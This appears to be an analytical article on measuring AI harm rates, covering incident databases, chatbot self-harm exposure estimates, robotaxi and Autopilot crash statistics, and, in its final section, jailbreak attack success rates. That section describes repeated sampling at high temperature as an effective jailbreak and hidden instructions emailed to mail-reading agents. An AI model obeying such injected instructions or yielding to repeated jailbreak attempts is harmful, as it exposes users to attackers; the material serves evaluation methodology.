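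Over those 48 months, the monthly rate fell by an average of 0.023 per million miles each month, or about 1.1 over the whole period. That decline would be large if it were real, but its p-value is 0.274. If the true trend were flat, chance would produce a slope at least this steep about 27% of the time. Abraham and colleagues say the result suggests that growth in deployment, not growing risk, drives the incident count. The data are compatible with that explanation but don't establish that the rate fell.

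Their preferred solution is to have experts read the entries and combine them with knowledge of the industry. They demonstrated this by using AIID entries to trace when Waymo and Cruise expanded in California and when Cruise withdrew. They assumed that companies seldom make their cars less safe, so changes in the number of incidents mostly reflect miles driven. This is a reasonable way to detect changes in exposure, but it can't test whether the cars became more dangerous, because it assumes they didn't.

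### Stand-ins for exposure

Deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio, have no equivalent of miles driven. Abraham and colleagues studied 296 AIID deepfake incidents and estimated exposure from stars on GitHub, a code-sharing site where users star projects to bookmark them. They added up the stars of eight deepfake tools, halved each star's weight every 24 months, and rescaled the total to run from 10 to 100. Their model assumes that incidents grow in proportion to this index, after accounting for changes over time and in media attention, which they estimated from Google searches.

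A star shows that a programmer took an interest in a tool, but not whether anyone ran it, how many fakes they made or how many people the fakes reached. Star counts also omit commercial apps whose code isn't public. The rescaling limits the growth of exposure to a factor of ten, however much the star count changed, and the model depends on that factor.

Abraham and colleagues found that adjusted risk rose to a lasting higher level around the start of 2022. The finding held when they changed the half-life of a star, although the date of the rise moved between September 2021 and February 2022. From February to September 2025 there were 13.2 incidents a month, the highest level in the data, but adjusted risk was close to its historical average because the number of stars had also grown. The main version of the analysis classifies these months as "Endemic Unmitigated", while another version classifies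 them as "Rare Mitigated". Abraham and colleagues leave open whether the risk really returned to normal or the number of stars in the denominator just grew faster than the number of incidents.

Mengesha and colleagues had a similar problem measuring exposure for wrongful arrests after police use of facial recognition. They estimated exposure by the share of American jurisdictions whose police use the technology. Extrapolating from surveys that ended in 2020, they put this share at 25% in 2023 and 27% in 2024. Yet police searches with one commercial product doubled over the same period. If searches doubled everywhere and the risk of each search stayed the same, wrongful arrests would double, and dividing them by the share of jurisdictions would make the rate appear to rise by 85%.

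Dividing by a denominator that hardly changes leaves the trend in a count almost the same. For investment scams that use deepfakes, the researchers considered dividing by the number of American adults online, which has been stable at about 96% of the adult population. The relevant exposure is the number of attempted scams, but scammers don't report their failures. Complaints to the FBI about investment fraud of all kinds rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025, but older surveys suggest that only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complain to an official body or consumer organisation. A rise in that share to 7.3% would explain the entire increase even if the number of victims stayed the same.

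Mengesha and colleagues therefore declined to classify the trend in these scams, in wrongful arrests or in AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms. Under their rules, they abstain when the plausible values for a quantity span more than a factor of 100 or experts can't agree on a range. Abstention is especially likely for deliberate harm, whose share of AIID incidents has risen every year since 2021, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository.

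### The same 0.15%, as a share and as a crowd

The best exposure figure for chatbots and self-harm comes from OpenAI, which reported in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had roughly 850 million weekly users by December 2025, so the same percentage would mean nearly 1.3 million people a week.

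Both versions are correct. The share helps someone estimate the chance that a randomly chosen user is in crisis. The number of people matters more to a company deciding how much to spend on safeguards, or to a health service that may have to treat those users. Multiplying the weekly number by 52 would not give the number of people in a year, because the same person may be counted in many weeks.

The 0.15% measures exposure, meaning the opportunity for harm. Neither version measures harm done by ChatGPT, because people have suicidal thoughts without using a chatbot, and a conversation about those thoughts can help.

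### Are chatbots getting safer for people in crisis?

Mengesha and colleagues wanted to know how many of Americans' chatbot conversations about suicide or self-harm include a response that encourages it or fails to discourage it. They found no direct count, so they estimated the number from other data, including the 0.15% figure.

The number of American chatbot users was estimated by taking the 18% of ChatGPT's weekly users who live in the United States and dividing by ChatGPT's share of web traffic to the main chatbots. The result was about 34 million users of all chatbots in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. The estimate assumes that 0.15% of these users had a relevant conversation each week, which adds up to about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

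To estimate harm, they used OpenAI's tests of how often its models gave "undesired" responses in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. Some of the test results were given as graphs or relative figures. From these results, they estimated a rate of 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. Applying these rates month by month gave about 2.4 million conversations with an undesired response in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

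Estimated harm therefore rose by about two thirds while exposure tripled, and the share of conversations with an undesired response fell from 60% to 33%. Mengesha and colleagues call this pattern of growing exposure and a falling rate "Mitigating". They use "Escalating" when both rise, and "Concentrating" or "Receding" when exposure falls.

The improvement comes entirely from OpenAI's percentages, and the user numbers provide no independent evidence that chatbots became safer. The researchers calculated harm by multiplying exposure by those percentages, so dividing harm by exposure gives back their average, weighted toward the busier months. If the undesired share had stayed at 60%, the estimate for 2025 would have been 7.2 million and the rate would not have changed.

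The 0.15% also comes from a single point in time, and the researchers applied it to all 24 months. One survey they cite found that twice as many American adults used chatbots for health information in 2025 as in 2024. If the share of users in crisis had also doubled, from 0.075% to 0.15%, the 2024 estimates would drop to 2 million conversations and 1.2 million undesired responses. Exposure would then have grown sixfold and undesired responses more than threefold, but the rate of undesired responses would still have fallen from 60% to 33%.

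OpenAI's percentages have their own weaknesses. They come from difficult test conversations, so ordinary conversations may go wrong less often. The totals of 2.4 and 4 million could therefore be far too high. OpenAI published no comparable figures for models before GPT-4o. Models can also behave worse in long conversations, and some users choose an older model over the default.

Mengesha and colleagues also applied the percentages to other companies' chatbots, which had more than a third of web traffic by late 2025. If those chatbots had stayed at 60% throughout, the overall rate for 2025 would be about 43% instead of 33%. That would be a smaller improvement on 2024, and the estimate of harm would rise to about 5 million. Chatbots that play characters, which are popular with teenagers, may have yet another rate.

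The annual totals also hide a decline in late 2025. On the researchers' own assumptions, undesired responses reached more than 600,000 in July 2025 and then fell to about 130,000 in December, close to the level of January 2024, when far fewer people used chatbots. The total for 2025 was higher than for 2024, but if OpenAI's figures are right, the problem was no longer growing by December. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a rise and fall within a period.

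### What "58.6% Mitigating" means

Mengesha and colleagues gave each estimate a 95% range. Harm could range from half to twice the estimate, and exposure could differ by a factor of up to 1.5 in either direction. They drew many sets of values from these ranges and classified 58.6% of the sets as Mitigating, 31.6% as "Unclassifiable" and 9.8% as Escalating.

With these ranges, the rate falls by more than a trivial amount in about 82% of draws and rises in about 14%. The method then moves weight from the named trends to Unclassifiable, and moves more when the draws disagree about direction. This adjustment makes the published 58.6% more conservative than the simulation result, so it is not the probability that the rate fell.

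The Mitigating weight also depends on ranges that the researchers describe as rough estimates. Narrowing the range for harm to a factor of 1.5 would raise the weight to about 79%, while widening the range to a factor of three would lower the weight to about 39%.

More seriously, the simulation draws harm and exposure independently, although the researchers calculated one from the other. Overestimating the number of users would inflate both, so the error would cancel out of the rate. Almost all the uncertainty in the rate comes from OpenAI's percentages and from how far they apply to real conversations and other chatbots. A range for those percentages would describe that uncertainty better than the simulation does.

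### Three entries that covered thousands

The researchers also searched the incident databases, hoping to find a lower bound for their estimates. The jump from 2 instances in 2024 to at least 10,014 in 2025 comes from their search of the AIID. Both entries for 2024 were individual suicides. The entries for 2025 included six individual cases, three reports of safety tests and three "composite" entries about broad patterns.

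One composite entry was a warning from the American Psychological Association about chatbots on Character.AI, a site for talking to invented characters. Another concerned characters on several platforms that seemed designed to promote harms including suicide. The last was based on OpenAI's statement about users who show signs of suicidal thoughts. The last two entries account for almost all of the jump. The number of users in crisis measures exposure, so part of a denominator was counted in the numerator.

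The OECD monitor's counts also exaggerated the trend because they included composites and duplicates. A search found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. Removing the composites and duplicates left one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025.

Neither database provides a useful lower bound. Dividing the AIID's counts by the estimates of 2.4 million and 4 million would imply that the chance of a harmful conversation entering the record rose three-thousandfold in a year. More likely, a few entries began to describe whole populations.

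### An index for insurers

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* averages four series to produce an incident index for AI in general: AIID incidents involving generative or frontier AI, lawsuits over such systems, a combined series of OpenAI's disclosures and a similar one for Anthropic. OpenAI's series includes notices under EU law, its own content moderation and reports of child abuse material. Anthropic's includes banned accounts and abuse reports. Before averaging, the paper sets each series to 1 in 2023 if it has data for that year.

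By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.77 and the usage index 19.26, so the ratio of incidents to usage had fallen to 19.6% of its 2023 level. The ratio still fell when any one series was left out, to between 11.2% and 30.9%. When two series were left out, it fell in 35 of 36 versions. The exception measured incidents using only the two companies' disclosures, and much of their 2023 data was missing.

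These checks show that no single series produces the result. They can't detect a fault that several series share, and the ratio still depends on both the danger and the chance that an incident is recorded. The researchers suspect that the AIID misses a growing share of incidents as AI failures become routine and attract less news coverage. If so, part of the apparent improvement comes from incidents going unrecorded.

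Other biases work in the opposite direction. Companies that invest in detection find more violations, and their figures include harm they prevented, such as content they removed before anyone saw it. The number of lawsuits depends on lawyers' interest as well as on injuries, and the series comes mostly from the United States. One bulk removal of shared links after a policy change made up over 80% of OpenAI's own-initiative moderation actions in 2024, and the researchers excluded it.

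The usage index has faults too. It gives business spending on AI models double weight to balance the consumer measures, and that spending grew 25-fold. An average of this kind leans toward the fastest-growing series. Spending also doesn't measure opportunities for harm, partly because reasoning models can use many more tokens on the same question.

The only comparison within one company shows a much smaller improvement. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold and daily ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so actions and reports per message fell by about 12%. Better detection could have hidden a larger improvement. Still, the gap between 12% in one year and about 80% in two years shows how much the results depend on what each index includes. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* calls its own result directional, and three annual data points of this quality can't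 support a stronger claim.

### Rates and absolute harm

Total harm falls only if the rate shrinks by a larger factor than exposure grows. When exposure triples, the rate must fall by more than two thirds. In the self-harm estimates, the rate fell by 44%, so the total rose. For a 19-fold increase in usage, the rate would have to fall by about 95%.

Rates are most useful when someone is choosing between products or checking whether a safeguard works. A total would count against a chatbot for being popular, and would make a dangerous one with few users look safe. Mengesha and colleagues warn that a naive reader would take rising totals to mean that chatbots were becoming riskier, when each conversation may have become safer.

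But more people can be harmed even as the rate falls, and hospitals and courts have to deal with all of them. Exposure is also partly a company's choice, since the company decides how fast to expand and whom to offer its product to. If a company halved its rate of harm while increasing its use tenfold, five times as many people would be harmed, yet a regulator that looked only at rates would not object. Mengesha and colleagues accept that a Mitigating trend can coexist with large and growing harm, and recommend reading every classification alongside the estimates behind it.

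Totals are also incomplete, because they leave out harm that the technology prevents. A robotaxi's crashes partly replace those of human drivers, and a chatbot may help someone who would otherwise have talked to nobody. Mengesha and colleagues say that a full analysis would subtract the avoided harm. That requires estimating what would have happened without the AI system, which is harder than counting harms or conversations.

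Rates are also easier to dilute with harmless use, much as a hospital vendor can lower its rate by recalculating risk scores more often. Counting only conversations in which the harm could occur prevents this, which is the main strength of the self-harm study's denominator. An index based on all users, tokens or spending can still be diluted this way.

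## Crash rates of automated vehicles, where the miles are known

Miles driven are a better measure of exposure than code repository stars, tokens or spending. An analyst still has to choose which miles, which crashes and which human drivers to compare, and those choices can shrink or reverse a company's advantage over human drivers. For example, including easy freeway miles can lower a crash rate, much as including harmless conversations lowers a chatbot's misuse rate.

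### Baidu ahead of Waymo

For years, California required companies testing automated vehicles to report their *disengagements* as well as their collisions and mileage. The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined a disengagement as a switch out of autonomous mode because the technology had failed or because safety required the test driver to take over. Journalists ranked the companies by miles per disengagement.

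In the 2019 reports, the Chinese company Baidu had the fewest disengagements per mile. Its four cars had six in 108,300 miles, according to TechNode's *Disengagements and the race for self driving supremacy* (2020). The Robot Report's *Self driving vehicles drove nearly 2.9M test miles in California* (2020) gives 110 disengagements for Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent, and 68 for Cruise. The table adds exact Poisson intervals.

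| Company | Autonomous miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu | 108,300 | 6 | 18,050 | 8,300 to 49,200 |
| Waymo | 1.45 million | 110 | 13,219 | 11,000 to 16,100 |
| Cruise | 831,039 | 68 | 12,221 | 9,600 to 15,700 |

Baidu's interval contains the intervals of the other two companies. At Waymo's rate, Baidu's cars would have had 8.2 disengagements on average, and six or fewer about 29% of the time. Three more disengagements would have ranked Baidu behind both companies. Tesla reported a single 12-mile trip with no disengagements, which gave it the lowest rate of all. That trip proves little, because the rule of three gives an upper bound of one disengagement every four miles.

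The South China Morning Post's *Did Baidu really do better than Google’s Waymo in California’s self-driving report?* recounts that one Chinese news site called the disengagement rate one of the best measures of a company's progress. In an article on LINE Today, however, Baidu's own self-driving unit agrees that comparing companies by disengagement rate is "not that meaningful" and says the figures are better for following one company over time.

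VentureBeat's *California DMV releases latest batch of autonomous vehicle disengagement reports* says Cruise drove 7,635 miles per disengagement in the first half of 2019 and 20,110 in the second. Its second-half rate was better than Baidu's for the full year. The intervals for Cruise's two rates (5,700 to 10,500 and 13,600 to 31,100) are too far apart for chance to explain the change. But Cruise attributed it to both upgrades and revamped testing procedures, and new procedures can cut disengagements without improving the car.

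The companies also counted different things, because the rule let each one decide when safety had required a driver to step in. Cruise did all its California testing in San Francisco, while Waymo and others also drove in suburbs, where takeovers are usually rarer. Chris Urmson, who ran the developer Aurora, told Claims Journal (*California Releases Autonomous Mileage Reports Car Makers Love to Hate*, 2020) that the ranking created "this kind of odd incentive", because test drivers might hesitate to take over. Waymo complained that the metric did not distinguish its performance from that of others, and Cruise's founder, Kyle Vogt, called it a myth that disengagements showed whether a car was ready for the public. Jim McPherson, a lawyer who specialises in automated vehicles, found some of these objections valid and others disingenuous, since the companies could have explained each disengagement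 better.

The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said the reports were not intended to compare one company with another (California DMV, 2020). The Robot Report still ranked companies for the following year, with Waymo first at 29,945 miles per disengagement, Cruise second at 28,520 and AutoX third at 20,367. Waymo's figure implies 21 disengagements and an interval of 19,600 to 48,400 miles, which contains both rivals' rates.

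California has dropped the measure. Officials wrote in the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* that it "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Under rules adopted on 28 April 2026, companies instead report takeovers that follow a system failure, but not precautionary ones. They also report hard braking, immobilised vehicles and miles travelled, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Someone must still judge whether a malfunction prompted the takeover, but that is a narrower question than whether safety required it.

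### Tesla's 273 crashes

Federal crash reports cover the whole country and separate driver-assistance systems from automated driving systems. Driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot (Level 2 on the industry's scale) steer and control speed while a human supervises. Automated driving systems do all the driving, at least under some conditions. The reports are far more complete than the AIID, whose monthly counts barely tracked California's collision reports, but they don't include miles driven.

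Streetsblog's *Fed AV Crash Report Underscores How Little We Know About Robocar Safety* (2022) reports that Tesla accounted for 273 of the driver-assistance crashes, or 69.6%, in NHTSA's first release of the data that year. The count is large enough to estimate that share fairly precisely, with a 95% interval of about 65% to 74%. But NHTSA warned that without exposure data the figures "cannot be used to compare the safety of manufacturers against one another".

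Manufacturers also differ in how likely they are to learn of a crash. Some cars send crash data to their maker automatically. With other cars, the maker may hear nothing unless the owner complains, and the owner may not mention that the system was on. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* notes that a company with better data links may report more crashes for this reason alone. Dividing crashes by miles driven would not correct for this difference in reporting.

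The reporting rules also changed in June 2025. Less severe crashes of automated vehicles now count only if property damage exceeds a certain amount, and two companies generally no longer both report the same crash. A lower count after that date is therefore weak evidence that the cars became safer.

Mengesha and colleagues found 537 federal reports of injury or damage involving automated driving systems in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. They estimated that the vehicles drove 57 million miles in the first year and 187 million in the second, so the rate fell from 9.4 to 5.5 reports per million miles. They estimated the 2025 miles by dividing Waymo's miles by its share of the industry, which they took as the average of its share of miles (49%) and its share of crash reports (68%). The two shares would be equal only if every company crashed at the same rate. Using just one of them would put the 2025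 rate as low as about 4.4 or as high as about 7.5. The rate falls either way, but the new damage threshold would have lowered it even if the cars had not changed.

When mileage is missing, researchers can compare the mix of crash types instead. If a fleet's intersection crashes fall by more than its crashes overall, they make up a smaller share of the total. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) uses this method to cover every company that files reports. The method can't measure how often a company's vehicles crash, because a fleet with ten times as many crashes of every type would have the same mix.

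### Autopilot's freeway miles

Starting in 2018, Tesla published the average distance its cars drove between crashes with Autopilot on, and with only active safety features such as automatic emergency braking. It compared these distances with a national average for all cars. In the first quarter of 2021, the distances were about 4.2 million miles with Autopilot and 2 million with only the safety features.

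The comparison does not account for where people use Autopilot. *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (Goodall, 2023) reports that drivers in one study drove 93% of their Autopilot miles on roads with speed limits of at least 55 miles per hour, compared with 30% of their other miles. In a national study that recorded 3,500 drivers in their own cars, crashes were 2.01 times as frequent per mile off the freeway as on it.

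Goodall's adjustment estimates what Autopilot's crash rate would be on an ordinary mix of roads. Call its freeway rate f. Its overall rate is then

0.93f + 0.07 × 2.01f = 1.07f

Tesla's figure for early 2021 was 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles, so f is 22.3. The drivers in the national study did only 28% of their miles on freeways. With that mix, Autopilot's rate would be

0.28f + 0.72 × 2.01f = 1.73f

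or 38.6. The same steps barely change the rate without Autopilot, from 48.8 to 49.5, because those drivers already used an ordinary mix of roads. Autopilot's advantage for the quarter drops from 51% to 22%.

The adjustment cuts Autopilot's average advantage over the 11 quarters from 43% to 10%. The adjusted advantage was 32% in early 2020, but in two quarters of 2019 the adjusted crash rate was higher with Autopilot than without it, by 7% and 9%. Nobody outside Tesla can tell how much of this variation is noise, because the company published miles per crash but not the number of miles or crashes.

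Autopilot's 10% average advantage depends heavily on the estimate that other roads are 2.01 times as dangerous as freeways. If they were 2.3 times as dangerous, the advantage would disappear. Goodall's ratio comes from crashes serious enough to report to the police, while Tesla counted those that set off an airbag or another active restraint. In the national study, airbag crashes happened slightly less often off the freeway, at 26 per 100 million miles compared with 29. With that ratio, the adjustment would leave Autopilot 47% ahead. But the study recorded only about nine airbag crashes, too few to establish which ratio is right. The road mix is also uncertain because it comes from 28 cars, mostly in and around Boston.

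Goodall also adjusted for age. Nearly half of Tesla owners were 55 to 74, and fewer than 1% were under 25, the group that crashes most. Adjusting Tesla's crash rates to match the age mix of American drivers raises them by about 11%, with or without Autopilot. This reduces any safety advantage over the general public but does not affect the comparison between driving with Autopilot and driving without it.

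Goodall considered a direct comparison with the public impossible because it was unclear which crashes Tesla's threshold included. The national study's rate is 27 per 100 million miles for airbag crashes but 668 for all severe or police-reportable crashes. Autopilot's adjusted rate of 38.6 would be 43% worse than the average driver's using the airbag rate, but 94% better using the broader one.

Some biases remain after all these adjustments. Tesla counts a crash against Autopilot if the driver switched it off less than five seconds before impact, which prevents the most obvious undercounting. But drivers often switch it off earlier than that to change lanes or leave a freeway, when driving is riskier. *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (Goodall, 2023) describes how Tesla revised its past reports in January 2022 into two categories, with and without Autopilot. As a result,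 the older and newer series don't match.

### Waymo and the human benchmark

Waymo publishes both its crash data and its mileage. In 2025 its researchers published a peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers over 56.7 million *rider-only* miles (those without a human driver). They found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. Waymo has since applied the same methods to 271.3 million miles, driven through June 2026 in five metropolitan areas.

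The counts below are calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals treat the human rate as exactly known. This assumption has little effect on them because human drivers cover billions of miles in these cities.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
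| Airbag in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The most serious category has the largest percentage reduction and the fewest cases, with only three. It includes a crash only if a police report confirms the injury, and Waymo marks cases as unknown when it can't get the report in time, so the count could rise. If the count doubled to six, the reduction would still be 90%.

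The numbers for a single city can be too small to support a conclusion. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes in Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Human drivers would have had about ten such crashes over Waymo's miles in Los Angeles, 3.6 in Austin and 1.9 in Atlanta. A fleet only as safe as human drivers would have about a 15% chance of having no serious crashes over the Atlanta miles, and the exact confidence interval there includes a rate almost twice the human one. In Los Angeles, such a fleet would be extremely unlikely to have no serious crashes. Waymo left Atlanta out of an earlier edition of its page because of the limited mileage.

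The human benchmark needs as much care as Waymo's own figures. Waymo based it on police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, excluding freeways and giving more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. Waymo's injury-crash rates in San Francisco and Los Angeles are similar, at 0.67 and 0.86 per million miles, but the human rates are 6.71 and 2.49. The reductions are therefore 90% and 65%, and they differ mostly because the human rates differ.

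Waymo also raised the human injury rate on the assumption that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Removing this correction would lower the reduction from 82% to about 74%. The airbag comparison has no such correction and still shows 82%, so under-reporting can't account for much of the gap.

Counting crashed vehicles instead of crashes nearly doubles the human benchmark. American drivers have about 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, and an average crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so the rate is 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so 3.3 is the fair comparison. Abraham and colleagues compare their AIID rate of 1.67 with a human rate of about 2.1 crashes, though they warn that the two definitions differ. The human rate of crashed vehicles would have been closer to what they measured.

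The comparison with human drivers does not correct for some differences. Waymo's cars sometimes travel with nobody inside to be hurt. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, and that airbags deploy whether or not the car is occupied. This answers most of the objection, because the reductions in airbag deployments and injuries are about the same. Time of day is harder to account for, because crashes are more frequent late at night and the public mileage data are annual averages.

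A more basic disagreement is over which human drivers to compare the vehicles with. Goodall (2021), in *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles*, points out that national crash rates include drunk and distracted driving, so a vehicle that only matches the average is worse than a sober, attentive driver. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) goes further, calling "safer than humans" an "unlivable standard". Waymo answers that it wants to know how its cars change the status quo, and that nobody publishes the miles driven by sober people. It also cites an insurance study covering 25 million miles, in which its cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars. Jonathan Adkins, who leads an association of state highway safety officials, complains in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds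 Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect automated vehicles to be flawless while quietly accepting human drivers' crash record.

Both sides can be right, because a city deciding whether to admit robotaxis needs to compare them with the average driver, while a passenger choosing between a Waymo and a careful friend needs to compare the Waymo with a careful driver.

### An independent count

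The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, has checked Waymo's advantage with its own method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the crash descriptions in federal reports from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They had already removed hundreds of redundant records, then about a quarter of the remaining crashes, such as those off public roads or with the automation switched off. They judged only 22% of the 736 crashes left likely to be police-reportable.

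Waymo had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles of driverless operation. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives rates of 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Allowing for chance alone, the reduction could be anywhere from about 60% to 76%. For injury crashes, IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports a reduction of 81%, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

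The overall result probably understates Waymo's advantage, because the human count includes only crashes that reached police records, while the Waymo count includes all that should have reached them. If half of the reportable human crashes are missing, the reduction is 84%. But the result depends on the researchers' judgment of written accounts, and the study is still a preprint.

The city results again show the effect of sample size. Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 4% higher than that of human drivers, but it began limited driverless operation there only in 2024. Waymo's later data for Austin, over 21 million miles, show 84% fewer injury crashes. The two figures measure different outcomes, so they don't prove that the first was due to chance, but the first was not a sound basis for ranking Austin last. The San Francisco result is harder to dismiss. IIHS found a reduction of only 35% in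 police-reportable crashes there, while Waymo reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes, so the result depends strongly on crash severity and on how the city's police record minor crashes.

### What a smaller fleet can show

The same study counted 89 police-reportable crashes for Waymo, 50 for Cruise and 10 for Zoox, another robotaxi company. It could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because the other companies did not volunteer their driverless miles. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) describes the same lack of mileage data, and IIHS has asked NHTSA to require standardised mileage reports.

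The crash count for Tesla's newer robotaxi service also has to be divided by miles driven in the same mode before it can show whether the service is safer than Waymo's. Dividing all 89 of Waymo's crashes by its driverless miles, for example, would have overstated its driverless crash rate by 39%, because a human was supervising in 25 of them.

Even with matching miles, a new fleet's crash rate would be very uncertain at first. If the fleet drove 1 million driverless miles and had four police-reportable crashes, its rate would be almost exactly the human average, but the 95% confidence interval would run from 1.1 to 10.2 crashes per million miles, which includes Waymo's rate of 1.28. From the same four crashes, supporters could say the fleet may be as safe as Waymo's, and critics could say it may be twice as dangerous as human drivers.

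By the rule of three, a fleet needs about 740,000 miles without a police-reportable crash to show that it beats the human rate in the IIHS study, and 2.3 million to show that it beats Waymo's. It needs about 14 million miles without a serious injury to show that it beats Waymo's human benchmark of 0.21 per million miles.

### RAND's 275 million miles

Because deaths are so rare, automated vehicles would have to drive about 275 million miles without one to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher than human drivers', Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated in 2016. The figure again comes from the rule of three, applied to the American rate of roughly 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Goodall gives the equivalent as 100 vehicles driving continuously for 12.5 years.

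Waymo was less than 4 million miles short of that distance at the end of June 2026, and it drives millions of miles a week. But that distance is enough only if nobody has died, and Waymo's page doesn't separate deaths from serious injuries. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two to about 578 million. The national rate also covers freeways and rural roads, while Waymo's comparison is for city streets.

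Even a fleet five times as safe as human drivers would have a 45% chance of at least one death in 275 million miles, and so of failing the test. Waymo says it does not yet have enough miles to detect a significant difference in deaths, and it relies on more frequent outcomes in the meantime. This is reasonable as long as the things that prevent injuries also prevent deaths, which the injury data alone can't confirm.

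Waymo also cites its reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, as evidence. In simulation, its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. Humans had caused all of those crashes, so the simulations can't reveal a kind of fatal crash that only an automated vehicle would have.

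## Attack success rates: how attempts are counted and success is judged

Red-team testers choose the number of trials, so they don't have to estimate exposure. But one tester may allow a single attempt at each harmful request while another allows hundreds, and they may disagree about which responses count as successes.

Chouldechova and colleagues point out that an attack success rate (ASR) is usually the share of goals achieved, not the share of attacks that succeed. A goal is normally one harmful request. Under one-shot scoring, the attacker gets one response to each request, while under best-of-K scoring, the attacker gets K responses and the request counts as a success if any of them succeeds. If a tester makes 50 attempts at each of 100 requests and exactly one attempt at each request succeeds, the best-of-50 ASR is 100%, even though only 2% of the attempts succeeded.

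### From 1% to 98%

If each attempt at a request succeeds independently with probability p, all K attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᴷ, so the probability of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 10% for 10 attempts, 39% for 50 and 98% for 392, even though the model is the same.

In 2023 Yangsibo Huang and colleagues proposed an attack that samples many responses under different decoding settings, which control how a model picks its next word. On Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta, they reported an attack success rate of 0.89 for their method and 0.31 for an established one, and concluded that theirs was more effective. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the new method had generated 392 responses to each request, eight under each of 49 settings, and used a scoring model to pick the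 most promising one. The established method had one response per request. A fairer test would have given it 392 attempts too, which was possible because it had already generated 500 versions of each attack. The new method may still be more effective, but the difference between 0.89 and 0.31 is not evidence that it is.

Chouldechova and colleagues then reran the experiment on two Llama 2 models with the same 100 requests, taking 49 responses under each of the 49 settings. The one-shot ASR stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, while the best-of-49 ASR climbed with temperature. The two rates can differ because the one-shot rate is an average, which doesn't show how successes are spread across requests. If 20 of the 100 requests succeed every time and the rest never do, both rates are 20%. The one-shot rate is also 20% if every request succeeds a fifth of the time, but the best-of-49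 rate is then practically 100%. Raising the temperature moved the models from the first pattern toward the second.

Repeating the same request was a strong attack. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 requests from another study, which had compared 17 attack methods at about 50 attempts each, and sent them unmodified to Llama 2 7B Chat. With 50 responses per request at a high temperature, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best of the 17 methods had scored 88% on that model, and most had scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so their scores aren't strictly comparable, but many of the elaborate methods probably did no better than repetition. The researchers want anyone who proposes a new attack under best-of-K scoring to show that it beats this baseline.

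Some of those 160 requests were hardly harmful, such as one asking how adult websites' subscriptions work. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering the ten requests in the political category would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in one case, be borderline in seven and be clearly allowed in two. In such a test, a helpful answer to an allowed question counts as a successful attack and raises the model's ASR.

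### A ranking that reverses

Suppose every attempt on system A has a 5% chance of success, whatever the request. On system B, attempts have a 50% chance of success for a fifth of the requests and no chance for the rest.

| Attempts per request | ASR of system A | ASR of system B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10% |
| 4 | 18.5% | 18.8% |
| 5 | 22.6% | 19.4% |
| 10 | 40% | 20% |
| 50 | 92% | 20% |

B looks twice as dangerous as A after one attempt. The two are almost level after four attempts, and after fifty A looks more than four times as dangerous as B. Uncertainty intervals would not help, since all ten numbers are exact.

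An analyst also cannot convert one column to the other by putting an average into the formula. B's one-shot rate is 10%, for which the formula gives a best-of-50 rate of 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5%, but B's true best-of-50 rate is 20%. The formula applies to each request separately, and the results are averaged afterwards. For a given one-shot rate, the best-of-K rate is highest when all requests are equally vulnerable and lowest when each request either always succeeds or never does. A one-shot rate of 10% is therefore compatible with any best-of-50 rate from 10% to 99.5%.

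### Which K suits which threat

One-shot scoring suits the ordinary user who asks once and accepts the answer, and it also suits some attacks on AI agents. If an attacker emails hidden instructions to a thousand people whose agents read their mail, each agent gets the message once. At a one-shot rate of 0.1%, the attacker can expect one victim.

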